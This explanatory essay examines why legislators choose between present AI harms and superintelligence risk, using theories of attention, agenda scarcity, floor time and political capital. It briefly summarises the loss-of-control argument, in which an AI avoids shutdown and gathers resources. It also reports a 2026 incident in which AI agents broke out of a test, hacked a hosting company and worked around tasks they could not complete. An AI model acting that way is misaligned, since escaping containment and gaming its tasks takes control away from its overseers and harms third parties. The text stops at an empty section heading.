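# How limited attention and political capital make policymakers choose between present AI harms and superintelligence risk

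## What are policymakers choosing between, and what is scarce?

Policymakers who deal with artificial intelligence (AI) face two broad kinds of danger. Existing AI systems already do harm. Scammers use them, some systems treat one group of people worse than another, and the data centres that run them increase demand for electricity. Far more capable systems, which nobody has yet built, might one day escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. Many politicians say they worry about both dangers, but they usually act on one or neither.

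The common explanation for why policymakers choose between present AI harms and superintelligence risk is scarcity. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) wrote that policymakers could in theory address both, but "limited attention, resources, and political capital often force prioritization". He was then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and he wanted leaders to put present harms first. Readers can accept his explanation without sharing that preference, but it has to be broken into its parts before anyone can test it.

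### Two kinds of risk, and the cases in between

Near-term harms come from AI systems already in use, and they grow gradually as more people and firms adopt the technology. For example, police forces that use AI to forecast crime hotspots repeat the known flaws of older predictive policing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that a legislative framework the White House issued in March 2026 asked Congress to protect children and keep electricity costs from surging. O'Shaughnessy calls such problems "evolutionary" because he sees AI as the latest stage in the decades-long growth in the role of mathematics and data in daily life. In his view, people were arguing about privacy, fairness and civil rights long before chatbots, and AI mostly makes the errors harder to spot.

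Superintelligence risk is the risk that AI systems far more capable than people escape control or are used to cause a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sets out the classic argument for the risk of losing control, which has two premises. The first is that a system's intelligence and its final goal are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The second is that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as getting more resources and avoiding shutdown, because those steps help achieve nearly any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence told to make paperclips combines these premises. Without any malice, it removes the humans who might switch it off and turns whatever it can reach into paperclips.

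The fears that circulate in Washington are more concrete. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz list AI that improves itself, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision) that escape their constraints, and bad actors or reckless governments that use AI to create deadly pathogens.

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to define where it begins. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced such a ban in September 2026. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their summary covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" as well as systems capable of dominating humans. Researchers usually call a system that only matches people artificial general intelligence and reserve "superintelligence"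 for one that surpasses them, so the proposed ban would cover artificial general intelligence too.

Several problems that legislators most want to discuss fall between the two definitions. Today's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can already carry out a cyberattack without superintelligence, and the damage may stop at one company's servers or take down a power grid. Biological misuse could cause a global death toll even if the AI stays under human control and only gives a person the help they ask for. Job loss starts as an ordinary near-term harm, but Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and at that scale it threatens political order too. The division is a matter of degree, but it is still useful because most bills are recognisably closer to one end.

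### How soon, how certain, how large

People often call present AI harms "near-term" risks and superintelligence a "long-term" risk, which suggests that they differ in timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed existing definitions and found that researchers used the labels to mean different things: how advanced the AI system is, when its effects arrive, how well anyone understands the problem, or how bad it could get. One author, in a single guide, defined "near-term" by date and "long-term" by the system's capability. All four properties are matters of degree, and a problem's place on one scale does not determine its place on the others.

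For a policymaker, the four scales reduce to how soon a harm comes, how certain it is, and how large it could be. A harm can easily rank high on one of these and low on another. Unfair automated decisions are already happening and researchers have documented them well, but Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the resulting inequality could become irreversible, which would make it a very large harm in the long run. An engineered pandemic might happen soon, or it might never happen.

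Confusing the size of a risk with its timing leads people to answer claims their opponents didn't make. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against treating superhuman AI as a threat because few experts in a survey expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case had never assumed it was close. Etzioni had answered a claim about size with evidence about timing. His evidence was still relevant to a legislator deciding when to act, since a distant danger can sometimes wait, unless the remedy takes just as long to develop.

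Multiplying probability by damage, the usual way to put different risks on one scale, doesn't help much either. In Kasirzadeh's textbook example, a medical chatbot gives wrong advice in 1% of consultations and a liability claim costs $500,000 on average, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. An insurer could in principle check both numbers, but nobody can check the equivalent numbers for superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, while Sanger and Volz mention warnings that put the chance of civilisation ending at perhaps 10%. These estimates describe different outcomes, and neither is based on a record of past cases. If a policymaker multiplied either one by the value of civilisation, the result would be enormous and would depend almost entirely on whose estimate they used.

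This is what critics mean when they call superintelligence risk "speculative". O'Shaughnessy used the word in 2023, arguing that developers might run out of good training text, costs might become unsustainable, and the models of the day made up basic facts. The reasons about capability now look weaker. In December 2026, AP described frontier models that solve complex, multistep problems independently and expertly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Observers quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) said this was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared.

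Others read the same event differently. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company's neglect of basic engineering practice and says talk of rogue machines excuses the company. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* adds that some of the agents' tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, so the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test.

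Khlaaf may well be right about the engineering, but the agents still did things that their developers had not intended and did not stop in time, so such failures are no longer speculative. It remains an open question whether careful engineers could keep control of systems far more capable than themselves. "Speculative" is a fair word for that part of the claim, though "uncertain" would be less contentious.

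### Attempts to redraw the line

Because the division is so blurred, several scholars have tried to replace it. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described a dispute between "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed instead to separate people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from those who develop it for society's benefit. People concerned about bias and people concerned about superintelligence would then be on the same side. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the supposed disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations set up for today's problems shape what is possible later, and that people working on today's problems could use the other group's forecasting.

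Kasirzadeh goes further and proposes a causal link between the two risks. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken institutions until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The more usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the accumulative case, disinformation erodes trust, insecure household devices give attackers a way into the power grid, automation destabilises the economy, and each problem makes the others harder to fix. If she is right, a government that works on near-term harms is also working on existential risk. But her main illustration is a thought experiment, and she doesn't address how to tell when the harms have reached a critical threshold, so legislators can't yet use the hypothesis to decide which harms to tackle first.

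Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that dividing people into an "ethics" camp and a "safety" camp is a caricature. Both camps support many of the same policies and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and many people belong to neither. The camps' root disagreement is about how likely AI agents are to get out of control. This contributes to further disagreements, including one about how far money and attention for one concern come at the other's expense.

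These writers make a good case that a person can hold both concerns without contradiction, but a legislature still has limited time to act on them. Even if the harms turn out to share a cause, a rule about chatbots and children and a rule about audits of frontier models need separate texts, with different experts to consult and different opponents to win over.

### Four scarce things

O'Shaughnessy's term "resources" covers at least agenda space and expert staff, which behave differently. Attention and political capital are also scarce, and there were examples of all four in Washington within a few days in September 2026.

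Attention is the time and thought that a person or institution gives to a problem. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning about where the industry was heading. In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, the policy adviser Sam Silverman says that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Superintelligence had come up in congressional hearings as early as 2023, so if Silverman is right, most members had given their attention to other things for three years even though the information was available.

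Agenda space is the limited number of hearings, committee meetings and floor votes that a legislature can hold in a session. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that dozens of members were promoting AI proposals when Congress returned on 14 September, but the House of Representatives had only four legislative days left before the election campaign. Attention to AI had risen sharply within a week, but the House had no extra days in which to act on it.

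Political capital is the support, favours and goodwill that a politician can use to win others' consent, and contested decisions use it up. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, called for a special session on AI, which would have made room for the issue on the agenda. House Speaker Mike Johnson, of her own party, was warning against that kind of emergency action. Luna needs Johnson's goodwill for whatever else she wants from the House, so openly disagreeing with him uses up political capital even if she never gets her session.

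Expert staff are the government employees who can judge technical claims, draft sound definitions, or test models. O'Shaughnessy notes that leaders are used to acting on uncertain forecasts, such as whether China will invade Taiwan, but are far less equipped to evaluate claims about AI. The shortage of experts also matters after a law passes. Senator Amy Klobuchar's planned bill on AI-enabled nuclear and biological threats would have developers work with government experts to test their models, so its effect would be limited by how much testing those experts have time to do.

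A government can relieve these shortages in different ways. It can hire experts if it has the money and can wait. More money won't give a legislature more days in September, but its leaders can decide how to use the days it has. The two risks also compete more for some of the four resources than for others. Hiring a pathogen specialist probably doesn't take someone away from auditing software for bias, but an afternoon of floor time spent on one bill can't be spent on the other.

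### The puzzle, and three ways it can come out

The puzzle is why a policymaker who accepts that present AI harms and superintelligence risk are both real, and who has the legal power to act on both, acts on only one. Scarcity isn't needed to explain inaction by someone who rejects one of the risks, such as President Donald Trump, who has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Nor is it needed to explain inaction by a regulator with no authority over frontier models. A press release takes almost no effort and introducing a bill takes little more, so only hearings, votes, funding and enforcement count as evidence of action.

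When policymakers favour one risk over the other, the cause may be industry influence rather than scarcity. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with the leading AI developers that applied only to models more powerful than any then in existence, and so largely spared the products already on sale. O'Shaughnessy cites this as an example of forced prioritisation, but he also notes that the terms mirrored what companies such as OpenAI had lobbied for. Officials can choose one risk because they have no time for the other or because a powerful industry wants them to, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

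One risk may crowd out the other, meaning that a gain in attention or resources for one causes a loss for the other. For example, hearings or funding for near-term harms might fall because those for superintelligence risk rise, or the reverse. Both issues may also advance together, in one bill or one wave of public concern. That would be evidence against the idea that the two compete for a fixed share, but attention and resources could still be scarce, since AI as a whole might be taking its extra time from housing or farm policy.

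Present harms and superintelligence risk may also both lose attention to a third issue, most obviously competition with China. Johnson told CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race to China, an objection that applies equally to a bill on bias and a bill on superintelligence. But attention to a third issue may also help the case for regulation. In the first week of December 2026, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia faced two congressional hearings over the danger that advanced chips might reach China. The hearings took up time that AI safety bills could have used, but AP reports that they left lawmakers feeling more urgency about regulating AI.

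## Why can a government deal with only a few problems at once?

The US government employs about two million civilians, so to some extent it can work on present AI harms and superintelligence risk at the same time. But very few of those people can pass a law or create a programme, and the few who can have limited time.

### From one person's attention to a government's

Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he compared information to rabbits and attention to lettuce, which became scarce in his neighbourhood once his neighbours' two rabbits bred.

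More reports on AI therefore don't help a senator who has no time to read the ones already on her desk. Simon's test for any new office or computer system meant to reduce an organisation's information load is whether it takes in more information than it passes on. An analyst who reads forty papers on frontier models and writes two pages passes this test, but forwarding all forty papers would add to the senator's reading.

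Organisations get round the limits of individual attention mainly by dividing up the work. Firms also steer what their members notice through control systems, communication and incentives, among other means (Jonaityte and Warglien, *Attention and Organizations*). Jones and Baumgartner (2005) apply the same thinking to government in *The Politics of Attention*. They argue that policymakers seldom lack information, because agencies, companies, academics and campaigners supply plenty of it. Policymakers find it harder to decide which information deserves a response.

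Specialised government units handle most problems in parallel. Tax officials process returns while aviation inspectors certify aircraft, and one agency can investigate a voice-cloning scam while another examines hiring software for bias. A unit can act on its own as long as it has the legal power it needs and nobody powerful objects. Otherwise the matter goes up to the president, party leaders and the full legislature, who have to deal with contested matters more or less one at a time.

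Most lawmaking seems never to become a public contest. Clinton and Lapinski (2008), in *Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress, 1891–1994*, found that only 11.9% of the bills signed into law in that period had a recorded vote in the House. This is only a rough measure of conflict, since members may have fought hard over some of the other bills in private.

Dividing up the work also has a drawback, because a unit's specialists share assumptions about what matters and filter out the rest. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of pesticides, where officials concentrated on raising farm output and treated evidence of environmental damage as irrelevant. Such evidence can accumulate outside the unit for years. When it finally reaches leaders, they turn to the subject all at once, and policy may change greatly in a short time.

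### Long calm and sudden jumps

Under punctuated equilibrium, Jones and Baumgartner's theory, overloaded officials ignore most signals, so most programmes hardly change from year to year. When a signal does get through, officials respond to years of neglected evidence at once. A chart of annual policy changes should therefore have a tall peak of tiny changes, fat tails of very large ones, and few medium-sized changes in between. Incrementalism, the older theory that policy moves in small steps, predicts roughly a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in a separate article, derive this result by assuming that officials adjust last year's policy in proportion to whatever they have learned since, which makes each change the sum of many small pieces of news.

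*Explaining Punctuations* charts changes in US federal spending by category from 1947 to 2009 and reports this shape, with a high peak, very wide tails and few changes in the middle range. Breunig (2006) gives an example from Denmark. Between 1985 and 1986, the median budget change across government programmes was 1.4%, but energy and environment lost more than 20% and the foreign affairs and justice ministries gained 13%.

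To compare budgets or countries, researchers need a number for how peaked and fat-tailed a chart is. The traditional measure, kurtosis, raises each deviation from the average to the fourth power, so a single extreme year can dominate a small sample. Workman and Thomas (2024) explain that policy scholars therefore like L-kurtosis, which works better with small samples. Roughly, researchers draw four yearly changes at random and subtract three times the gap between the middle two from the gap between the largest and the smallest. They average the result over all possible draws, then divide a quarter of that average by half the average gap between two random changes. Evenly spread changes score 0 and a bell curve scores about 0.12. Higher scores mean that the middle values bunch together while the extremes lie far out.

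Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, studied the United States, Belgium and Denmark over several decades. In all three countries, they found more friction, meaning resistance to change, at later stages of the policy cycle, which runs from raising an issue to making law and spending money. Sudden shifts in the news alone would not obviously explain why policy changes become more abrupt at later stages. The pattern suggests that each extra round of agreement delays change and makes it larger when it comes.

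Researchers still disagree about how much the fat tails prove. The tails themselves seem secure, since *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014) found them highly robust, but their cause is less certain. *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* points out that they distinguish the two theories only if the spread of the news reaching government stays steady over time, and opinion surveys suggest that it doesn't. A government that always responded in exact proportion to events, and neglected nothing, would still produce a tall peak and fat tails over a decade of nine quiet years and one turbulent one. Workman and Thomas add that scholars have recently debated whether L-kurtosis captures what the theory is about, and *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020) warns against reading a simple mathematical law into budget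 data.

Budget charts also don't show whether a jump in spending on one subject held another back, which is what matters most for AI. They show only that spending on a given subject stays steady and then jumps, and every category could in principle jump in the same year. The rush of AI proposals in Congress in September 2026, after years of little interest, looks like the pattern Jones and Baumgartner describe, but it doesn't show whether interest in superintelligence pushed present harms off the agenda.

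### The queue for the floor

The way legislatures use their time gives more direct evidence of competition. *La organización de las legislaturas democráticas*, the Spanish edition of Cox's 2006 essay *The Organization of Democratic Legislatures*, starts from the fact that every important bill needs a vote of the full chamber and a day has only 24 hours. Cox then imagines a legislature with no rules for sharing that time, where any member may propose anything and speak for as long as they like.

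When members want to pass more bills than there is floor time for, a queue forms, and members find it easier to delay a bill than to pass one. A member can keep talking until the others meet her demands, so a bill needs almost everyone's consent even though the formal rule is a majority vote. Members also make speeches to impress voters at home. Each gains from their own speech while the whole chamber loses the time, so they overuse the floor much as herders overgraze common land.

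Cox argues that busy legislatures escape this by making their members unequal. Everyone keeps one vote, but a few office-holders decide what the chamber votes on. The British House of Commons did this in the 19th century and the US House of Representatives near the end of that century, both by limiting ordinary members' power to delay and giving leaders more power to propose. Today the House Rules Committee writes the terms on which the House debates particular bills. Senators generally leave it to the majority leader to call up business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motions to Proceed to Consider Measures in the Senate* (2015). So an AI bill that most members would support may never get a vote because a handful of people preferred to use the time for something else.

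A dispute over one bill can delay unrelated business. In March 2015 the Senate was about to debate a bill against human trafficking when Democrats noticed a provision limiting spending on abortion services abroad, which had been in the text for two months. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020), in *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, describe how the resulting fight delayed the vote on a new attorney general. The bill then passed by 99 votes to 0. Opponents can also cause such delays on purpose, and *Limited Obstruction* (2017) analyses how obstruction works in the Senate when time is scarce. Even a minority that is certain to lose the final vote can delay a bill so long that the leader picks another one.

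### Required business comes first

Leaders can choose how to spend only part of their time. *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate* (Walker, 1977) places the Senate's business on a scale from "required" to "chosen". Matters that recur on a schedule, such as annual spending bills and expiring programmes, are at the required end. Next to them are matters that events force on the Senate. A modern example would be the attacks of 11 September 2001. The problems that senators pick freely are at the other end, and there are far fewer of them because required business has taken much of the time.

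Adler and Wilkerson's *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* develops this into a distinction between "compulsory" and "discretionary" issues. Its example of a compulsory issue is the 2003 extension of drug coverage under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Republicans then held both Congress and the presidency, and they did not usually seek to expand the welfare state. But pollsters had told party leaders that they had to do something about prescription costs before the next election. Voters' concerns put the issue on the agenda, and the party's preferences determined the details, such as a ban on the government negotiating prices with drug companies.

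Expiring laws get priority because, as Adler and Wilkerson explain in *Agenda Scarcity, Problem Solving, and Temporary Legislation* (2013), a temporary law lapses and leaves no policy if Congress does nothing, whereas a permanent law continues. They found that recurring issues made up a substantial proportion of the bills House members introduced, the bills the House passed, and its recorded votes. A first law on frontier models doesn't have this advantage, since there is no earlier version that could lapse.

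Brookings' *Budget-Related Roll Call Votes in the House* (2017) reports that budget matters accounted for 114 of the House's 641 recorded votes in 2013, or 17.8%, and 265 of 564 in 2014, or 47.0%. These shares are only a partial guide to required business. They leave out expiring programmes unrelated to the budget and include tax bills that nobody was obliged to pass, and one spending bill can produce dozens of quick votes on amendments. Still, the jump between the two years shows how much the room for other business can vary.

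A crowded calendar also changes how to judge a politician's record. Another of Adler and Wilkerson's chapters, *Agenda Setting in a Problem-Solving Legislature* (2013), opens with Arthur Bentley's 1908 remark that most successful bills win "a fight for space in the calendar" rather than a fight with direct opponents. Members who get many bills passed often owe it less to skill than to handling programmes that Congress had to renew anyway. Similarly, an AI bill that dies without a vote may have had few opponents.

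### The same limit outside the chamber

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, describes "public arenas" such as newspapers, courts, legislative committees, campaign groups and foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, which is the number of problems it can deal with at one time. This capacity is limited because, for example, newspapers have only so much space and foundations can make only so many grants. People also have limited concern left for strangers after worrying about their own families and jobs. The number of problems the public treats as serious therefore depends more on the capacity of the arenas than on how many harmful conditions exist.

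Hilgartner and Bosk distinguished two kinds of competition, both of which affect AI. Problems compete with one another, as AI does with housing, and definitions of the same problem compete to become the accepted one. If editors and committee chairs treat AI as a single topic that deserves one slot, people who define it as a problem of fraud and bias are competing for that slot with people who define it as a problem of losing control. The two groups could be rivals even in a year when AI as a whole gets far more coverage than before.

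The arenas also influence each other. Journalists follow hearings, and committee staff read newspapers, so a problem that gets attention in one arena tends to spread to the rest. This makes it hard to tell where a problem first gained attention. For the same reason, an issue can lose attention in several arenas at about the same time.

### Who may act, and who understands the subject

A bill normally goes through a committee before it reaches the floor, and each committee has jurisdiction over only certain subjects. AI issues are split among several committees. In the House, Financial Services handles bias in mortgage lending, Education and Workforce handles job loss, Energy and Commerce handles children's safety online, and Armed Services handles weapons. The Science Committee oversees the federal standards agency that works with companies on testing frontier models.

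In *Turf Wars* (1997), the political scientist David King showed how congressional committees compete for new subjects. The House's written rules list each committee's jurisdiction but can't cover every new technology. When a bill fits no category, the parliamentarian, who advises on where to send bills, relies heavily on precedent. A committee can build a claim to a new subject by holding hearings on it and drafting bills so that they are referred to that committee. A burst of AI hearings may therefore partly reflect competition for jurisdiction, and doesn't necessarily mean that a law is close. In *Structure and Opportunity* (2006), Adam Sheingate likewise linked the attention Congress gives an issue to the structure of committee jurisdictions.

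Splitting a subject among committees lets them work in parallel, as Jones and Baumgartner describe, so five committees can study five AI problems in the same week. But when one bill covers several of those problems, more than one committee may have a claim on it, and a chair can hold it up just by not scheduling it. This is probably less of a problem for present harms, since most resemble something a committee already handles. The risk of losing control of a very capable system falls partly under several committees but isn't the main business of any of them.

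Committees also need people who can explain the technology. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who moderated Simon's talk, chaired a House subcommittee on science and complained of a "Problem-Overwhelmed World". He later became the first director of the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to give its members expert advice on technical subjects. The office wrote about 750 reports and background papers. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it, arguing that other bodies could do the work more cheaply. In Simon's terms, Congress had closed an office whose purpose was to take in more information than it passed on. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since taken on technology assessments.

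Lewallen and colleagues classified 21,830 congressional hearings held between 1971 and 2010 by whether members discussed a problem, checked how an existing policy was working, or examined a proposed solution. Only 309 of the hearings were about science and technology, although this partly reflects which committees they sampled. Of these, 31% examined a proposed solution, compared with an average of 44% across all issues. The share also fell by about 4 percentage points with each two-year Congress, by far the largest drop for any subject. That rate can't be exact, because a steady decline that steep would take the share below zero, and it covers four decades, so it doesn't support firm conclusions about the office's closure. The decline still matters for AI, because members who hear that a technology is dangerous but never examine a draft rule don't find out whether the rule would work.

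### An invented example

Some simple arithmetic shows how these limits combine. Take an imaginary legislature whose floor meets for 30 weeks a year. The budget and the annual defence bill take 12 weeks, expiring programmes take 7, and appointments and unexpected events take 3. That leaves 8 weeks. If each contested bill needs 2 weeks, the legislature can deal with four of them:

(30 − 22) ÷ 2 = 4

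Suppose a legislature has time to pass four major bills this session. Its leaders have promised voters a tax bill and an immigration bill, so an AI bill has to compete with housing and health care bills for the other two places. If AI gets one, supporters of a law on chatbots and children will have to compete for it with supporters of a law on frontier-model audits, even if every member would vote for both.

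Suppose a foreign war takes up 4 more weeks. Required business grows by less than a fifth, from 22 weeks to 26, but the number of contested bills that fit falls by half, from four to two. If the leaders keep their promises, AI gets no time, even though no member has become less worried about it. The time each bill takes matters just as much. If sponsors settle their disputes in advance and each contested bill needs only 1 week, eight bills fit in the original 8 weeks.

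### Can leaders simply make more room?

All the numbers in the example can change. Leaders can cancel a recess, put several measures into one bill or leave the details to an agency. Figures from Adler and Wilkerson suggest that they have often done this. Congress passed about 750 laws per two-year term in the 1940s and 1950s and about 450 in the 1990s and 2000s, but the total length of the laws passed in a term grew from around 2,600 pages to well over 6,000. Even required business is partly Congress's own choice, since it decided to write so many laws that expire.

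The House's floor schedule isn't always full, either. House Rules Committee Democrats (2025) reported that the House had held fewer votes than in the first session of any other Congress in over 35 years. They were attacking Speaker Johnson, and they counted votes rather than hours, but if the figure is right, it weakens any claim that the House had no time that year. A bill with broad support can still fail to get a vote. The Hoover Institution's *Revitalizing the House* (2024) recommended closing loopholes so that every bill with 290 cosponsors, two-thirds of the House, would reach the floor.

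Cox answers much of this question in his essay. A legislature can add days to its session, but its members have to give up other activities to attend. He calls a legislature busy when one more day in session would make its members give up a lot in total, counting each member's lost campaigning or private business. By this definition, even a chamber that meets for only part of the year can be busy. In September 2026, every extra day would have kept House members away from the voters they needed.

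Delegation also has drawbacks. Supporters must first win a floor vote to give an agency power over frontier models. Cox notes that the chamber always keeps the right to take such powers back, so the losing side can reopen the argument whenever it has the votes. If the agency has too few experts, issues will wait at the agency instead of on the floor.

The objection does rule out a fixed limit on how many problems a government can handle. A government can take on more when its leaders think a problem is worth the effort, as they usually do after an attack or a financial crash. "We ran out of time" is therefore a good explanation for an AI bill's failure only if the chamber was already busy. If it was meeting less than usual, its leaders probably had time for the bill but didn't want to use up goodwill on it.

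## What is political capital, and what makes an AI law expensive?

When leaders have time to take up a bill but don't, people in Washington tend to say they didn't want to spend political capital on it. Political capital is the set of reasons other people have to go along with a politician, and scholars have never agreed on how to measure it.

### A balance that runs down

Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Harry Truman's White House, gave the classic account in *Presidential Power* (1960). He argued that a president's formal powers achieve little by themselves, because members of Congress and senior officials have their own powers and supporters. Presidential power is "the power to persuade", and persuading mostly means bargaining. A president is in a stronger bargaining position when other politicians expect him to reward help and punish opposition, and when they believe the public supports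 him. He can also give orders, as Truman did when he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951, but Neustadt saw this as a painful last resort.

Paul Light's *The President's Agenda* (1982) treats political capital more like a budget. Light counted party support in Congress, public approval and the margin of victory as capital. He observed that it usually shrinks over a term, as approval slips and the president's party loses seats in midterm elections, while the president's staff get better at their jobs. New presidents therefore have the most support when their teams know the least, and Light advised them to move quickly anyway. That advice probably suits a tax cut the party has planned for years better than a first law on frontier models, which a new team would still have to learn how to write.

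Mark Bennister, Paul 't Hart and Ben Worthy tried to measure leaders' political capital with their Leadership Capital Index (2015). Researchers score a leader from 1 to 5 on ten indicators, for a total between 10 and 50. Some indicators come from records, such as poll ratings and years in office, while others require judgement, such as how far the leader shapes the party's policies. The index can show that a prime minister was stronger in one year than in another, but not how much of that strength a particular bill would use up.

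Critics object that political capital can't explain why politicians win or lose, because people judge how much capital a politician had by whether she won. After his re-election in 2004, George W. Bush said he had earned political capital and intended to spend it. His party held 55 Senate seats, but his plan for private Social Security accounts never reached a floor vote, and commentators decided that he had less capital than he thought. The journalist Michael Hirsh argued in *There's No Such Thing as Political Capital* (2013) that events can suddenly change what a president can do. He pointed to gun control, which the school shooting at Newtown had put back on the agenda. Two months after his essay, a bill on background checks for gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate and failed because it needed 60.

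That shortfall of six votes is more useful than any statement about Barack Obama's political capital, because anyone could have estimated it in advance. Political capital becomes testable if observers replace it with things they can record before the result is known. The most direct is the number of votes a bill lacks. Another is what its sponsors have already given up, which observers can see by comparing drafts. A third is the time left before an election, since members become less willing to take a risky vote as the election approaches.

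None of these is a perfect substitute, because members hide their real positions to get a better deal, and a sponsor may present as a concession something she never wanted. But these substitutes do give figures for the Congress that meets in January 2027. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If they all voted for an AI bill, they would be four senators short of the 60 that most bills need. With every member of Congress voting, they would be 11 votes short of overriding a veto in the Senate and up to 31 short in the House.

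### Sixty senators and a signature

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains why those numbers matter. Senators can keep debating most bills until 60 of them vote to stop, and a president's veto stands unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override it. The politicians whose consent decides the outcome, whom Krehbiel calls pivots, are therefore usually less keen on the bill than the average member.

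Suppose a scale of AI rules runs from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict), and present law stands at 2. Every politician has a preferred point and supports any bill that brings the law closer to it. A senator who prefers 4 will accept anything up to 6, because 6 is as far from her ideal as the present law is. The sponsors want 8. If we line up the senators from strictest to most lenient, the 51st prefers 6 and would accept 8, so a simple majority would pass the bill unchanged. The 60th senator prefers 4, so the sponsors have to come down to 6. If the president prefers 3, he won't sign anything above 4, and the sponsors end up moving the law by two points instead of the six they wanted.

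A president who prefers 2 or less will veto any tightening, so the sponsors need the 67th senator's vote to override. If the president prefers 2.5, the strictest possible law is 3. With a president who would veto stricter rules, present law can't move in either direction if it lies between the preferred points of the 41st and 67th senators. The 34 most lenient senators can uphold the veto, and the 41 strictest can block weaker rules. Krehbiel called this range the gridlock interval. It also protects state AI laws from a Congress that wants to preempt them.

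The model leaves out parties and puts everyone on one scale. Real politicians can trade one subject for another, so a pivotal senator may accept a stricter bill in return for something else she wants. Sponsors use political capital to make these trades. The further a bill is from what the pivots want, the more its sponsors must weaken it or concede on other subjects.

The president's signature may be the hardest thing to secure for frontier-model rules. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports. National Law Review concludes that AI bills without veto-proof majorities will need support from both parties or a place in a must-pass bill, which is harder for a president to veto. Some near-term measures already have enough votes to advance in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And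 Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it, but this was a procedural vote on a bill with many other provisions, so it doesn't prove that 73 senators would back the data-centre provisions alone.

### What money does to the price

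AI companies and their investors entered the 2026 campaign early. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures are from the start of the election year and don't show what either side had spent by November.

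Leading the Future's first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored his state's frontier-safety law. An undecided member who sees the campaign against Bores has to consider that her own vote might bring advertisements into her district, and she may ask the bill's sponsors for more in return for her support. Safety groups can use the same method. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

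Companies also lobby between elections, with mixed results. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the Computer & Communications Industry Association's opposition to a broad AI bill in Connecticut, which the governor signed even though the group had asked him to veto it. Voters can also make an AI bill less politically risky. An exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring found that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters. That group includes both people worried about electricity bills and people worried about catastrophe, so the poll doesn't show which kind of AI bill became safer to support.

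### China, for and against

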